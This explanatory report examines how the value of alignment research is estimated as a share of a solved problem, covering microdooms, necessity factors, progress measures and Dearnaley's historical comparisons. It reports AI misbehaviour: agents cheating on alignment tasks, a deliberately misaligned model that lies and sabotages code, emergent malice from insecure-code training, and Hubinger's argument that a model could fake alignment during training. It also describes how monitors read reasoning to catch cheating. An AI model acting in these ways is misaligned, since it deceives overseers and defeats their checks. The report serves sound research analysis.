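# Measuring alignment research as a share of a solved problem: how such estimates work and where they fail

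## How the calculation works

AI alignment research is the study of how to make advanced AI systems reliably pursue what people intend or value. The challenge of doing this is called the alignment problem. Researchers train models to follow human preferences, examine the computations inside them, and test whether a model will deceive its operators when it would benefit from doing so. Much of this work is meant to prepare for superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. Many people in the field think human survival may depend on the alignment problem, because a superintelligence with the wrong goals could do irreversible damage.

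Several people have tried to estimate how much alignment research is worth. One way is to assume that researchers will eventually solve the whole problem, estimate what the solution would be worth and what share of it they have worked out so far, and then divide the credit for that share among the people who did the work. This gives a value for a year of research, a paper or a career. The arithmetic is simple, and nearly all the difficulty is in estimating the inputs.

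### The stakes and the units

The outcome of value at the end of the calculation is existential success, which means that humanity avoids extinction and the permanent loss of its potential, and so keeps a good long-term future open. Its opposite is existential catastrophe. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* defines an existential risk as a threat of premature extinction for Earth-originating intelligent life, or of permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses a similar term, "OK outcome", for any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe, whether the future that follows is mediocre or splendid.

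Nobody knows which future will arrive, so the calculation deals in expected value: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, then add up the results. A ticket with a 1 in 100 chance of winning £500 has an expected value of £5. For the future as a whole the sum nearly collapses to a single term. *The Basic Case for Better Futures* counts the value of a future after existential catastrophe as near zero, where "near" means within 0.1 percentage points of zero on a scale whose 100% mark is a future at the 99.99th centile of what one thinks possible. The catastrophic branch then adds almost nothing, and what remains is

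expected value of the future ≈ probability of existential success × value of the future given success.

One factor can be high while the other is low. Forethought's *Better Futures* gives the example of someone who puts the chance of survival this century above 80% but expects a surviving civilisation to reach less than 10% of the value of the best feasible futures. The calculation in this report treats alignment research as changing only the chance of survival.

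Even a very small change in the first factor can matter. Greaves notes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that the catastrophes in question are so large that any action which lowers their probability by a tiny amount could plausibly have very high expected value. People in the field measure these changes in microdooms. One microdoom is a one-in-a-million change in the probability of existential catastrophe, so a fall in risk from 20% to 19.9999% averts one. The unit measures absolute change, so a fall from 70% to 60% averts 100,000 microdooms, as does a fall from 20% to 10%. If the catastrophe would kill all of the roughly eight billion people now alive, averting one microdoom saves 8,000 of them in expectation, not counting later generations. Two people can also use the unit to compare their estimates of a research project's effect when one expects 10<sup>20</sup> future people and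 the other 10<sup>40</sup>, because it doesn't depend on how many people will live in the future.

Effort needs a unit too. A person-year is one person working full time for a year, or two people working half time.

### From a whole solution to a share of one

An aligned superintelligence does not guarantee existential success, and a failure to solve alignment does not rule it out. Engineered pandemics or nuclear war could ruin a world with perfectly aligned AI. A world without a solution might still come through, for instance because nobody builds the dangerous systems. The calculation therefore needs the difference that a solution makes, here called the necessity factor:

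necessity factor = probability of existential success if alignment is solved in time − probability if it is not.

In an invented example, if the chance of success is 0.9 with a solution and 0.7 without one, the necessity factor is the difference, 0.2. This is less than the 0.3 chance of failure without a solution, because a 0.1 chance of failure would remain even with one.

Algebra shows why the difference is the right quantity to use. If *a* is the probability of success with a solution, *b* is the probability without one, and *q* is the probability that researchers solve alignment in time, then the overall chance of success is *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*, or *b* + *q*(*a* − *b*). Raising *q* from 0 to 1 adds *a* − *b*, the necessity factor. A complete solution, compared with no solution, is therefore worth the value of existential success multiplied by that factor.

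Defining a complete solution is harder. One condition in Joe Carlsmith's essay *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* is that people can get a significant portion of the benefits of superintelligence from some superintelligent agents. Under that definition, a world that stayed safe only by never building such agents would not have solved the problem, though it might well achieve existential success.

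The last step hands out the credit. The contribution share is the fraction of a full solution credited to one researcher, one year of work or one paper. With it the formula is complete:

**value of a piece of work = value of existential success × necessity factor × contribution share.**

Measured in microdooms, the first term drops out, and the credit is the necessity factor times the contribution share times one million.

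Nobody can read a contribution share off a paper. The usual way round this is an average over the whole field, and here the share solved comes in, meaning the fraction of the alignment problem that researchers have solved by a given date, on some stated measure. Divide it by the person-years spent so far:

contribution share of an average person-year = share solved ÷ person-years spent.

### A worked example

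Suppose that 10,000 person-years of research have solved 10% of the alignment problem. Both figures come from Roger Dearnaley's *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026). Dearnaley calls the 10% a gut feeling and puts a wide range around the 10,000. The necessity factor of 0.2 is made up for this example.

Each person-year has then contributed an average of 0.10 ÷ 10,000 = 0.00001 of a solution. Multiplying this by 0.2 gives 0.000002, or 2 microdooms. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, that is an expected 16,000 present lives saved per person-year. The field as a whole has contributed 20,000 microdooms so far, out of 200,000 for a full solution.

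A higher estimate of past progress raises the credit per person-year and lowers the estimate of the work remaining. Suppose the same 10,000 person-years solved 20% of the problem instead of 10%. Credit per person-year doubles to 4 microdooms. If progress continues at the past rate, the whole solution would take 50,000 person-years instead of 100,000, so the work remaining falls from 90,000 person-years to 40,000.

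| Share solved by 10,000 person-years (illustrative) | Credit per person-year, necessity factor 0.2 | Implied total effort | Effort remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 microdooms | 1,000,000 person-years | 990,000 |
| 10% | 2 microdooms | 100,000 person-years | 90,000 |
| 20% | 4 microdooms | 50,000 person-years | 40,000 |
| 50% | 10 microdooms | 20,000 person-years | 10,000 |

The columns move together because they express the same information in different forms. The implied total is person-years spent divided by share solved, and the contribution share is its reciprocal, share solved divided by person-years spent. If an average person-year solved one hundred-thousandth of the problem, the whole problem takes a hundred thousand average person-years, so anyone who doubts the second claim has to doubt the first.

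All of these credits are averages over past work, so they don't measure what one more researcher would add today, which can be much smaller.

### Calculations people have made

Most published estimates start with a guess at how much the whole field lowers the risk and then divide up that reduction, without estimating the share of the problem solved.

One rough estimate published online counts years of human life. Its cautious case assumes that 8.3 billion people each have 40 years left, or 332 billion years in all, and that extinction is 30 years away, which puts the last quarter of those years, 83 billion, at stake. If the field has a 1% chance of cutting the risk by 1%, it saves 8.3 million years in expectation. Divided among 10,000 researchers working for 20 years, that comes to about 40 years of life per person-year of research, roughly the time an average person has left.

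The same author's central case assumes that each person would live 60 more years, that the population grows somewhat, and that extinction is only 10 years away. This puts about 500 billion years of life at stake. A 50% chance of cutting the risk by 5% saves 12.5 billion of those years in expectation. Divided among 2,500 researchers working for five years, that is a million years of life per researcher per year. At 40 years to a life and 2,000 working hours a year, each researcher saves about one life every five minutes. The author also tried a high case, in which people live until the heat death of the universe and the population grows by 2% a year, but dropped it when the number became too large for a calculator.

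The cautious and central answers differ by a factor of about 24,000. In the cautious case, the field is assumed to avert 100 microdooms over 200,000 person-years, or 0.0005 per person-year. In the central case, it is assumed to avert 25,000 over 12,500 person-years, or 2 per person-year. Guesses about the field's effect and size therefore account for a factor of 4,000, and the years of life at stake account for the remaining factor of six. Both cases also multiply every threatened year by the cut in risk, which treats extinction as otherwise certain. If the author's 5% means a twentieth of a risk below 100%, the benefit shrinks in proportion.

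The central case gives 2 microdooms, the same as the worked example above. The match is a coincidence, not corroboration, but it makes the two methods easy to compare. The life-years estimate starts from a direct guess that the field lowers the risk by 2.5 percentage points in expectation, without using a share solved. The worked example reaches a similar figure, 2 points, by multiplying a share solved of 10% by a necessity factor of 0.2.

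Direct guesses of this kind go back at least a decade. *How much does work in AI safety help the world?* (2015) described an interactive tool for estimating one person's chance of averting catastrophe by joining the AI safety community. Users entered the total existential risk from highly capable AI, the percentage of bad scenarios that doubling the community would avert, and the community's eventual size. The post also suggested that a career with much less than a 1 in 10 billion chance of averting catastrophe (0.0001 microdooms) is probably a poor use of one person's share of influence over the future, because fewer than ten billion people are alive and together they seem to have a large influence over it. In *Expected impact of a career in AI safety*, Jordan Taylor (2022) used a simpler method. He gave the research community a 10% chance of averting disaster in scenarios where AI would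 otherwise be misaligned, and divided by the expected number of people in the field.

*What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* (2026), by a first-year university student weighing a career, makes a more elaborate estimate, meant as a deliberately sceptical floor. It assumes a 0.75% chance of AI catastrophe, a 5% relative cut in that risk for each doubling of cumulative research effort, and 3.6 working years before AI becomes as capable as people. Because a junior researcher produces less than an average one, it counts the 3.6 years as 1.7, against a field total of about 15,000. It then keeps only 30% of the result, to allow for the chance that someone equally good would have filled the post. With about 90 billion present and future people at stake, the career comes out as equivalent to donating $13.6 million to charities recommended by GiveWell, an evaluator of global health programmes.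 Working backwards from the estimate's cost per life gives only 0.03 or 0.04 microdooms for the whole career.

One input, the 0.75%, was wrong. The student had attributed it to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, but a member pointed out that the group's 2022 estimate was 25%. The result is almost proportional to this number, so correcting it alone would raise the career's estimated impact to about one microdoom. The student left the text unchanged, warned that other inputs might also be wrong, and now endorses the post only as a demonstration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

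Set beside these, the share-based calculation replaces one guess, the field's total effect on risk, with two: how much of the problem researchers have solved, and how much depends on solving it. The exchange has something to recommend it. People can argue about progress by pointing to particular methods and experiments, which is hard to do with a bare percentage of risk averted. But the exchange works only if the two guesses really do multiply together, and the worked example took four things for granted in order to multiply them:

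1. **A known total.** The alignment problem has a definite size, so that "10% solved" is 10% of something.
2. **Additive work.** Contributions sum to a solution without overlapping or depending on one another, and a tenth of a solution earns a tenth of the value of the whole.
3. **Equal researchers.** Every person-year, whoever worked it and whenever, moves the share solved by the same amount.
4. **An independent necessity factor.** The 0.2 stays at 0.2 whether researchers have solved 10% of the problem or 20%, and whether the whole of it takes 50,000 person-years or 100,000.

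## What it means to have solved a share of the problem

A claim that researchers have solved 10% of the alignment problem means little until somebody says what 100% would be. Defining 100% requires deciding which AI systems the solution has to work for, how often it may fail, and whether the problem counts as solved once someone knows a method or only once developers use it. People who decide differently can report very different shares for the same research.

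### What would count as solved

In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith says that to have solved the problem, people must have built superintelligent agents, be able to safely get them to use their main beneficial abilities, have access to the main benefits of superintelligence, and have avoided a loss of control. By loss of control he means that AI systems seeking power against their designers' intentions become the dominant actors on the planet. He says people have *avoided* the problem if they never build superintelligent agents, and have *handled* it if they build them but can safely use them only for, say, mathematical research. In both cases people are safe and might still get the benefits another way, such as through less capable AI or enhanced human minds.

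This definition is modest. It doesn't require a method that works on the most powerful systems anyone could ever build. People need only have access to the benefits, so they have still solved the problem if they could use AI to cure cancer but choose not to. It is also enough for one developer to succeed. Carlsmith accepts the awkward consequence that somebody could solve alignment and the world could still lose control soon afterwards, because a more reckless developer's system is already loose. He stops there partly because whoever gets that far has safe, superintelligent help with what comes next. In the calculation, a modest definition makes a given amount of progress a larger share of the whole, but it also makes the whole less valuable, since a solution of this kind guarantees less.

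*alignment is infinite* takes the other extreme and defines the "big alignment problem" as keeping things going well for as long as people and their successors keep getting better at thinking. On this view, each new way of thinking brings challenges that nobody can prepare for much in advance, just as a bright person in 1900 could hardly have prepared for the internet. No textbook could ever cover the whole subject, and any progress is an infinitesimal fraction of all possible progress, so the share solved will always be zero. The essay doesn't conclude that all research is equally good. It also separates out some small, finite problems, such as ending the present period of high risk from AI, and a percentage can make sense for one of those.

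Carlsmith's conditions describe an outcome, so they don't set an acceptable failure rate, but anyone judging a method in advance needs one. Suppose one method leaves a 1% chance each year that people lose control, and another leaves 0.01%. Over a century, the first gives a 63% chance of at least one loss of control (1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>), and the second about 1%. Two people could agree about every experiment and still disagree about how much work remains, because one would accept the first method as a solution and the other would accept only the second.

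The calculation also needs a solution that the relevant developers have adopted in time, since a method they ignore doesn't change anybody's chance of survival. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, doesn't expect failure in a world where the whole job is to train away bad behaviour that people can easily detect. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* disputes this, on the ground that governments and AI developers would first have to take extinction risk more seriously. The two papers could agree on how hard the research is and still disagree about whether anyone would apply it.

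### Four ways to measure progress

Defining a solution leaves open how to measure progress toward it. Suppose, as an invented example, that researchers have divided the alignment problem into ten subproblems and solved four of them. They have spent 10,000 of the 100,000 person-years that a solution needs. Their work has cut the probability that people lose control of advanced AI from 50% to 40%. There is a 30% chance that the problem is easy enough for their present methods to suffice.

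The simplest measure is the number of subproblems closed divided by the number on the list, which gives 4 of 10, or 40%. The result depends heavily on how the list is divided. Splitting one open subproblem into five changes the count to 4 of 14, or 29%, while splitting a closed one instead changes it to 8 of 14, or 57%, though no research has happened in either case. Weighting subproblems by importance would help, but the weights have to come from some other measure. Deciding that a subproblem is closed also takes judgement. Hubinger argues that developers have so far met only the easy version of several problems, such as models that openly write their misaligned reasoning in their chain of thought. A subproblem that researchers close in its easy version may reopen when models learn to hide such reasoning.

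In the earlier worked example, dividing effort spent by effort needed gives 10%, but the total of 100,000 person-years came from a guess that 10% of the work was done, so the result can't support that guess. This measure adds information only if the total comes from elsewhere, such as a comparison with past engineering projects. The share also rises when effort is wasted. Suppose researchers spend another 10,000 person-years on failed ideas and learn nothing from them, so that 90,000 person-years of useful work remain. They have now spent 20,000 out of 110,000, and the share has risen from 10% to 18% although they are no closer to a solution.

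A third option is the share of the original risk that research has removed:

share of risk removed = (original risk − present risk) ÷ original risk.

Here that is (50 − 40) ÷ 50, or 20%. The original risk has to mean what the risk would be today if nobody had done any alignment research. An estimate from ten years ago won't work, because AI has become far more capable since then, and the danger may have grown while the research was reducing it. Nobody can observe this no-research risk, so both numbers in the numerator are estimates.

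The fourth measure starts from uncertainty about how hard the problem is. In 2023 Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew an informal scale of difficulty with five marks: trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P versus NP, and impossible. Making steam engines work took long but fairly ordinary engineering. The Apollo programme, which put people on the Moon, took an enormous organised effort. P versus NP is, roughly, the mathematical question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. It has been open since the 1970s, and more money and staff might not settle it without a new idea.

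Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides the same spectrum into three scenarios. In the optimistic scenario, existing methods are already largely sufficient. These include reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. In the intermediate scenario, success takes a substantial scientific and engineering effort. In the pessimistic scenario, the problem is essentially unsolvable and nobody should build very advanced AI.

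Since nobody knows where on the scale alignment lies, each person has to spread probability across it. The share solved is the total probability on the levels of difficulty that present methods can solve. To continue the invented case, suppose someone puts 10% on trivial, 20% on steam engine, 35% on Apollo, 25% on P versus NP and 10% on impossible. If present methods could solve a steam-engine problem but nothing harder, the share solved is 10 + 20 = 30%. With these figures it can never exceed 90%, because no method can solve an impossible problem. And if "trivial" means that AI systems behave well without any special effort, researchers can't take credit for the first 10 points.

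*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023) makes the scale more precise by defining each level by the technique that would be enough. At level 2, human feedback suffices. At level 4, people need AI systems to help them supervise other AI systems. At level 6, they also need tools for inspecting a model's internal processes, and at level 9 they would have to abandon deep learning. The post put the methods then in use between levels 2 and 3. The levels only rank the possibilities, and the steps are unequal, with big jumps between 5 and 6 and between 7 and 8, so this placement does not mean the methods were 20% or 30% of the way to a solution. Probability weights avoid this problem because they need only the order of the levels, not the distances between them. The order is also uncertain, and the post presents it as one person's attempt.

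An estimate of 30% on this measure means there is a 30% chance that present methods are already enough, not that researchers have done 30% of the work that alignment will turn out to require.

The same state of affairs therefore gives four different shares, and we can use the formula from the previous section to test which one belongs in it. If loss of control always means existential catastrophe, and a complete solution would remove all 50 percentage points of that risk, then the necessity factor is 0.5 and the formula gives the field's reduction in risk as 0.5 times the share solved.

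| Measure (invented case) | Calculation | Share solved | Fall in risk according to the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subproblems closed | 4 ÷ 10 | 40% | 20 points |
| Effort spent | 10,000 ÷ 100,000 | 10% | 5 points |
| Risk removed | (50 − 40) ÷ 50 | 20% | 10 points |
| Difficulty covered | 10% + 20% | 30% | 15 points |

We assumed that the true fall in risk is 10 points. Only the third measure gives that result, and only because the fall was used to calculate the measure. This is a serious problem for the whole approach, because a share-based calculation was meant to avoid guessing the field's effect on risk directly, and the third measure requires that guess. The other three measures fit the formula only if someone can show that they rise in proportion to the fall in risk.

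### Benchmark scores

A fifth measure has the advantage that experiments produce it. A benchmark is a fixed set of tests with a scoring rule, and the share solved is the part of the gap between a starting score and the best possible score that a method closes:

share of gap closed = (new score − starting score) ÷ (best possible score − starting score).

An early version comes from 2023 work at OpenAI on weak-to-strong generalization, in which researchers studied whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. No such systems existed, so they used a weak model in place of the human supervisor. The weak model labels a set of examples, making some mistakes, and a stronger model trains on those labels. The gap is the difference between the weak model's own score and the score the strong model reaches when it trains on correct labels. *Performance gap recovered* is the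 share of that gap the strong model closes when it trains on the weak model's labels. If the weak model scores 60%, and the strong model scores 90% with correct labels and 75% with the weak model's labels (all invented figures), training has recovered half of the gap.

The measure was still in use in 2026. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) examined whether Claude models could do research on supervising smarter systems. Jengar reports in *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* (2026) that human researchers recovered 23% of the performance gap in seven days, while nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% in five days.

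The experimenters can calculate the gap only because they have the correct labels. When an AI system gives answers that no person can check, nobody has those labels, so the best possible score and the remaining gap are unknown. The 97% figure therefore does not mean that the supervision of superhuman AI is 97% solved.

A larger study followed in August 2026. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents ten kinds of bad behaviour to reduce:

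- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief
- jailbreaks, or complying with a harmful request in disguise
- prompt injection, or obeying instructions hidden in material the model is processing
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination
- social bias
- privacy violation
- reward hacking, or exploiting a flawed measure of success
- concealing uncertainty.

For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, spent about half an hour training a small open model, received scores on three to five benchmarks, and tried again. A monitor blocked methods that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. A separate check disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

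The agents made progress on all ten failures. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, they closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. On deception, the automated methods closed an average of 85% of the gap across runs. Methods from six experienced human researchers closed an average of 20%, but the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. For every failure, the top-ranked method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and none of the methods they report as successes came from those attempts.

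They also tested a case closer to the one that worries people, where a weaker AI aligns a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours training an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit covering all ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, reached 72%.

These results are good evidence that AI systems can already do one kind of alignment research quickly and cheaply. They don't show that improving scores on all ten failures amounts to solving alignment. "Ten of ten" counts the failures on which scores improved, so a failure with 26% of its gap closed counts the same as one with 96%. Even a perfect score would only mean that a model passes the tests for these ten failures.

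The list also left out the hardest work. Chen and colleagues chose failures that public benchmarks could measure, which they contrast with tasks where people struggle to judge success, such as getting a model to reveal what it knows when nobody can check the answer. A superintelligence would constantly pose problems of this second kind. Some failures are also too new, or too minor in today's models, for anyone to have built a benchmark, so the agents would have no score to improve.

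Most of the evidence comes from models with two to seven billion parameters, which are small by current standards. In the main experiments the agents fixed each failure separately, often in different models, so no single model received all ten repairs. Reducing one failure can make another worse, which is why the Opus experiment treated all ten together. As a side effect, scores for following instructions fell in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, and passed the check only because the drops were within its margin of error. The researchers did not test whether the improvements last through long further training on other tasks.

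### Whether the shares add up

Credit can be divided by simple addition only if two pieces of work together earn the sum of what each earns alone, whichever comes first. Effort meets this condition, since person-years add up whatever they produce, but risk removed does not. If two independent safeguards each halve the risk, the first takes it from 50% to 25% and the second from 25% to 12.5%, so a safeguard removes half of the original risk if it comes first and a quarter if it comes second. Difficulty covered also fails, because two methods that both handle steam-engine problems cover the same 30%, and the second one adds nothing.

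A count of solved subproblems describes real progress only if the pieces still work when developers put them together, and there is some evidence that they may not. Anthropic has found that teams of AI agents working towards a common goal produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents do.

Chen and colleagues built this kind of dependence into their scoring. They combine the benchmarks for each failure with a geometric mean, which for three benchmarks means multiplying the three shares and taking the cube root. If one benchmark fails to improve, the score is zero. Suppose a method has closed 10% of the gap on each of three benchmarks, for a score of 10%. Raising one benchmark to 80% lifts the score to 20%, raising a second lifts it to 40%, and raising the third lifts it to 80%. The three equal improvements add 10, 20 and 40 points only because of their order. This is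 a sensible way to score a model whose safety depends on its weakest part, but a poor basis for crediting researchers one at a time.

Fixed end points are easier to find for narrow measures than for broad ones. A benchmark ends at a perfect score, and a list of subproblems ends when the last one is solved, but reaching either end may not solve the whole problem. The risk measure ends at zero or at whatever failure rate people decide to tolerate. Nobody knows the total effort needed until the work is done, and the upper limit of the difficulty measure depends on how much probability each person puts on "impossible".

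These end points also change as researchers discover new subproblems and discard old ones. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models and reported that its pre-release audits had not indicated misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour. A model can score lower on the longer list of tests than on the old one even if the model hasn't changed. Similarly, adding two open subproblems to the invented list lowers the share solved from 40% to 33%, while removing two open ones instead raises it to 50%.

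Hubinger gives a real example of a problem that has mostly gone away. In early 2024 he listed three ways in which AI models might come to behave badly in situations that people can't check, with a probability that each would prove catastrophic:

- 5–10% for misalignment that arises in pre-training, the stage at which a model learns to predict text
- 10–15% for later training that accidentally selects a misaligned character
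- 20–25% for training on long tasks in the real world, which could reward seeking power.

By late 2025 he had lowered his estimate for the first problem to 1–5%, because models trained only to predict had stayed predictors as they grew. If each problem counts equally, one of the three has nearly disappeared. If the problems are weighted by the midpoints of his ranges, and added as though they never overlap, the change removes 4.5 of 42.5 percentage points, or about 11%. Some of that reduction came from discovering that the danger was smaller than it looked, which raises the share counted as solved even though no one solved that part of the problem.

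Estimates of how much risk has been removed hold up better after a new danger is discovered if they are stated in percentage points rather than as a share of the original risk. Suppose researchers estimate that the risk has fallen from 50% to 40%, then find an existing danger that adds 10 points to both figures. The fall is now from 60% to 50%, so the share removed drops from 20% to 17%. The field has still removed 10 points, or 100,000 microdooms, provided that the new danger doesn't undermine the earlier work.

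Researchers may also discover the most serious problems last. Anthropic warned in 2023 that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful AI systems exist. Until then, researchers could raise benchmark scores and solve more subproblems in either kind of scenario.

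## Estimates of the share solved so far

Few researchers give a number for how much of the alignment problem the field has solved. Roger Dearnaley, who has followed the subject since 2009, gives one in *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* He thinks the field may be about 10% of the way to a solution (the figure used in the first worked example), or 20% excluding the laborious, detailed work that tends to come late in a safety project. Other researchers mostly describe which parts of the problem have turned out easier than they feared and which parts nobody has faced yet, so readers have to infer a share themselves.

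### Comparisons with steam engines and Apollo

Dearnaley estimates how many person-years of work the three middle marks on Olah's scale of difficulty represent. For steam engines, he counts only people who worked mainly on safety, from about 1700 until engines were reasonably safe around 1900. For Apollo, he counts all the rocket work leading to the Moon landings, beginning in 1903, because he found it hard to separate safety from the rest. He estimates that about 10,000 person-years have gone into alignment so far, within a range of 3,600 to 27,000, and then asks how far each project had come after the same amount of work.

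| Project | Total effort in person-years | Date it reached 10,000 | Share of total effort by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam-engine safety | 15,000–30,000 | 1880–1890 | 33–67% |
| Rocketry through Apollo | 3.3–3.7 million | about 1950 | 0.3% |
| P versus NP | unknown (3,000–6,000 so far) | not yet | unknown |

The dates and totals are Dearnaley's, and the last column divides 10,000 by his totals. He judges alignment to be less advanced than steam-engine safety was in the 1880s, when he considers that work nearly done, but more advanced than rocketry was around 1950, when American engineers had test-fired captured German V-2 missiles and were starting to design a better one. He therefore expects alignment to take more work than steam-engine safety and less than Apollo. A share of 10% is consistent with that expectation, because it implies a total of 100,000 person-years, which is several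 times the steam figure and about a thirty-fifth of the Apollo figure.

Many other shares would fit too. The comparison only places alignment somewhere between 0.3% and 67%, and Dearnaley picked 10% on a gut feeling.

Language models supplied most of the other numbers, but not the 10%. Claude Opus 4.5 researched the steam-engine estimate, and Dearnaley also credits Opus with the figures for rocketry and P versus NP. Several chatbots estimated the effort spent on alignment.

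The steam-engine figures contain a discrepancy large enough to matter. They divide the work into four parts:

- 100–300 person-years for early inventors
- 500–1,200 for the science of thermodynamics
- 2,000–8,000 for safety engineering and codes
- 10,000–20,000 for boiler inspectors.

The low ends add up to 12,600, somewhat below the stated 15,000. A note beside the last item gives 500 to 1,500 inspectors working for 45 years, or 22,500–67,500 person-years. The smaller figure listed for that item may reflect there being fewer inspectors at first, but the post doesn't explain it. Using the larger figure, steam-engine safety would have taken 25,000 to 77,000 person-years and been only 13–40% finished after the first 10,000. Alignment at 10% would then be only a little behind, which would weaken the case for calling it harder than steam engines.

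Leaving the inspectors out has the opposite effect, making alignment look clearly harder. Inventors, scientists and engineers together account for only 2,600–9,500 person-years, and on Dearnaley's central count, alignment researchers have already put in more than that without solving their problem. The result of the comparison therefore depends on whether routine inspection is counted. That choice also explains the difference between Dearnaley's 10% and 20% figures.

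The P versus NP figures show a different limit of the method. Dearnaley makes what he admits is an arbitrary guess at how far mathematicians have got, and arrives at a total of 6,000 to 60,000 person-years. That is about as much work as steam-engine safety and far less than Apollo, although P versus NP sits above Apollo on Olah's scale. Above Apollo, the scale measures how much a problem depends on a new idea that very few people are equipped to look for, rather than the amount of work, so a share of person-years is a poor measure of progress on such a problem.

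### What has changed since 2022

To judge how much of the work is done, Dearnaley reviews what has happened since *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, a 2022 post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Dearnaley credits with founding the field. The post lists many reasons why advanced AI might kill everyone. Yudkowsky wrote it about five months before ChatGPT came out, when few researchers had talked to a large language model, an AI system that learns mainly by predicting text. Dearnaley uses the list as a record of what most of the field, including himself, believed at the time.

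Some of the old worries were about kinds of AI other than language models. Researchers once expected to have to write human values into a formula by hand, which looked hopeless because even a passable description might fill a gigabyte. They also feared that an AI might form concepts too unlike ours for people to explain what they wanted. Language models pick up human values and concepts from text. Dearnaley acknowledges that this removes less danger than it might seem to, because a superintelligence could understand that people want to live and still not care.

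He attributes other developments partly to luck. Models turned out to reason better when they write out their steps, which lets a monitor read the reasoning. In one study of models that cheated on their tasks, a monitor that watched only their actions caught 60% of the cheating, while one that read their reasoning caught 95%. Most models will also admit to misbehaviour about half the time when asked, and a little extra training raises that rate.

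Other advances took more work. In February 2025 researchers reported that training a model to write insecure code could make it malicious in general. By June several teams had traced the change to a malicious character the model had learned from its training text, and had shown how to reverse the change. Researchers also build misaligned models on purpose to practise on. In November 2025 Anthropic described one it had made by deliberately mishandling its own training environments. The model was willing to lie and sabotage code to keep cheating.

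This review is good evidence that the share solved is above zero. It doesn't support 10% over 3% or 30%, because Dearnaley doesn't weight the items and says most of the concerns on Yudkowsky's list remain valid.

His distinction between luck and hard work also affects the calculation, because alignment researchers didn't cause AI companies to build language models. Suppose, for illustration, that half of Dearnaley's 10% came from the switch to language models and half from 10,000 person-years of research. With a necessity factor of 0.2, the credit per person-year falls from 2 microdooms to 1. The remaining work doubles from 90,000 person-years to 180,000, because researchers have made progress at half the rate the 10% implied.

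Dearnaley is more confident about an upper limit. He is fairly certain the field has done less than 40% of the work, because he expects a long final stage in which people already know what to do and are reducing the chance of failure. Transformer's early 2026 article *No, alignment isn't solved* gives an idea of how long that stage could be. It reports AI professor Stuart Russell's view that companies would have to make their systems millions of times safer to match the risks people accept from nuclear reactors.

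If each tenfold cut in the failure rate takes the same effort, an assumption made up for this example, then a millionfold cut takes six equal steps. The first step removes 90% of the risk but is only a sixth of the work. After that step, one person could correctly say the problem is 90% solved, measured by risk removed, and another could correctly say 17%, measured by work done.

### Objections to the comparison

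A commenter on Dearnaley's post objected that a person-year of research achieves more now than in the nineteenth century because results spread faster, tools are better, and alignment researchers can run many experiments with modest resources. A few people also produce much of the important work in any field, so headcount is a poor measure of output. Dearnaley replied that his 10% estimate is based mostly on the last five years, so it already reflects the faster pace.

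The reply supports the 10% estimate but not the comparison with steam engines. If a modern person-year is worth two Victorian ones, alignment has had the equivalent of 20,000 Victorian person-years of work. On the original figures, steam-engine safety was at least two-thirds finished after that much work, so alignment would look further behind, and harder, than Dearnaley suggested.

A more serious objection is that engineers made steam engines and rockets safe by watching them fail. In 1769, Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle without brakes, which steam pumps had not needed, and he is said to have driven it into a wall. Later engineers could learn from his mistake. If the first serious failure of a superintelligence kills everyone, people have to work out the safety measures beforehand, and the history of steam engines is weak evidence of how much work that takes.

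Researchers disagree about how far this applies to AI. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, told Transformer that developers can improve their safeguards step by step as models improve. Dearnaley adds that a misaligned system needn't be misaligned all the time. If one model behaved well in 99% of conversations and sought power in the rest, people might contain it with the kinds of checks that already let institutions function despite unreliable staff. Both arguments depend on early failures being survivable. They support the comparison with steam engines much more strongly for models that come before superintelligence than for superintelligence itself.

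### Easy parts and hard parts

Evan Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* explains why progress on present models might be a small part of the whole, though it gives no percentage. Hubinger thinks these models are fairly well aligned. He says the choice between the values Claude 3 Opus would reach on reflection and those of a typical person would be close, and he would probably pick Claude's. He still thinks alignment could be as hard as the Apollo program, because researchers have not yet encountered the problems that led people to expect difficulty.

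The first of these problems is supervising a system smarter than its supervisors. When he wrote, in late 2025, people could still check a model's work by reading it and correct any mistakes they found. They lose that ability once the work is too complicated for them to follow.

The second is making sure that a model behaves well for the right reasons, so that it keeps doing so where nobody can check. Hubinger worries most about training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a business. He argues that such training rewards a model for gathering money and influence, and may turn it into an agent with lasting goals. Such an agent would have a reason to act aligned during training, so that its developers don't change its goals. Since it would already behave well, further training on results wouldn't push it towards better goals. Developers had done little training of this kind, so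 researchers had barely begun to test the argument.

At the midpoints of Hubinger's 2024 probability ranges, long real-world tasks accounted for 53% of the total. This suggests that more than half of the danger on his list came from something researchers had hardly been able to test. The list left out the problem of supervising smarter systems.

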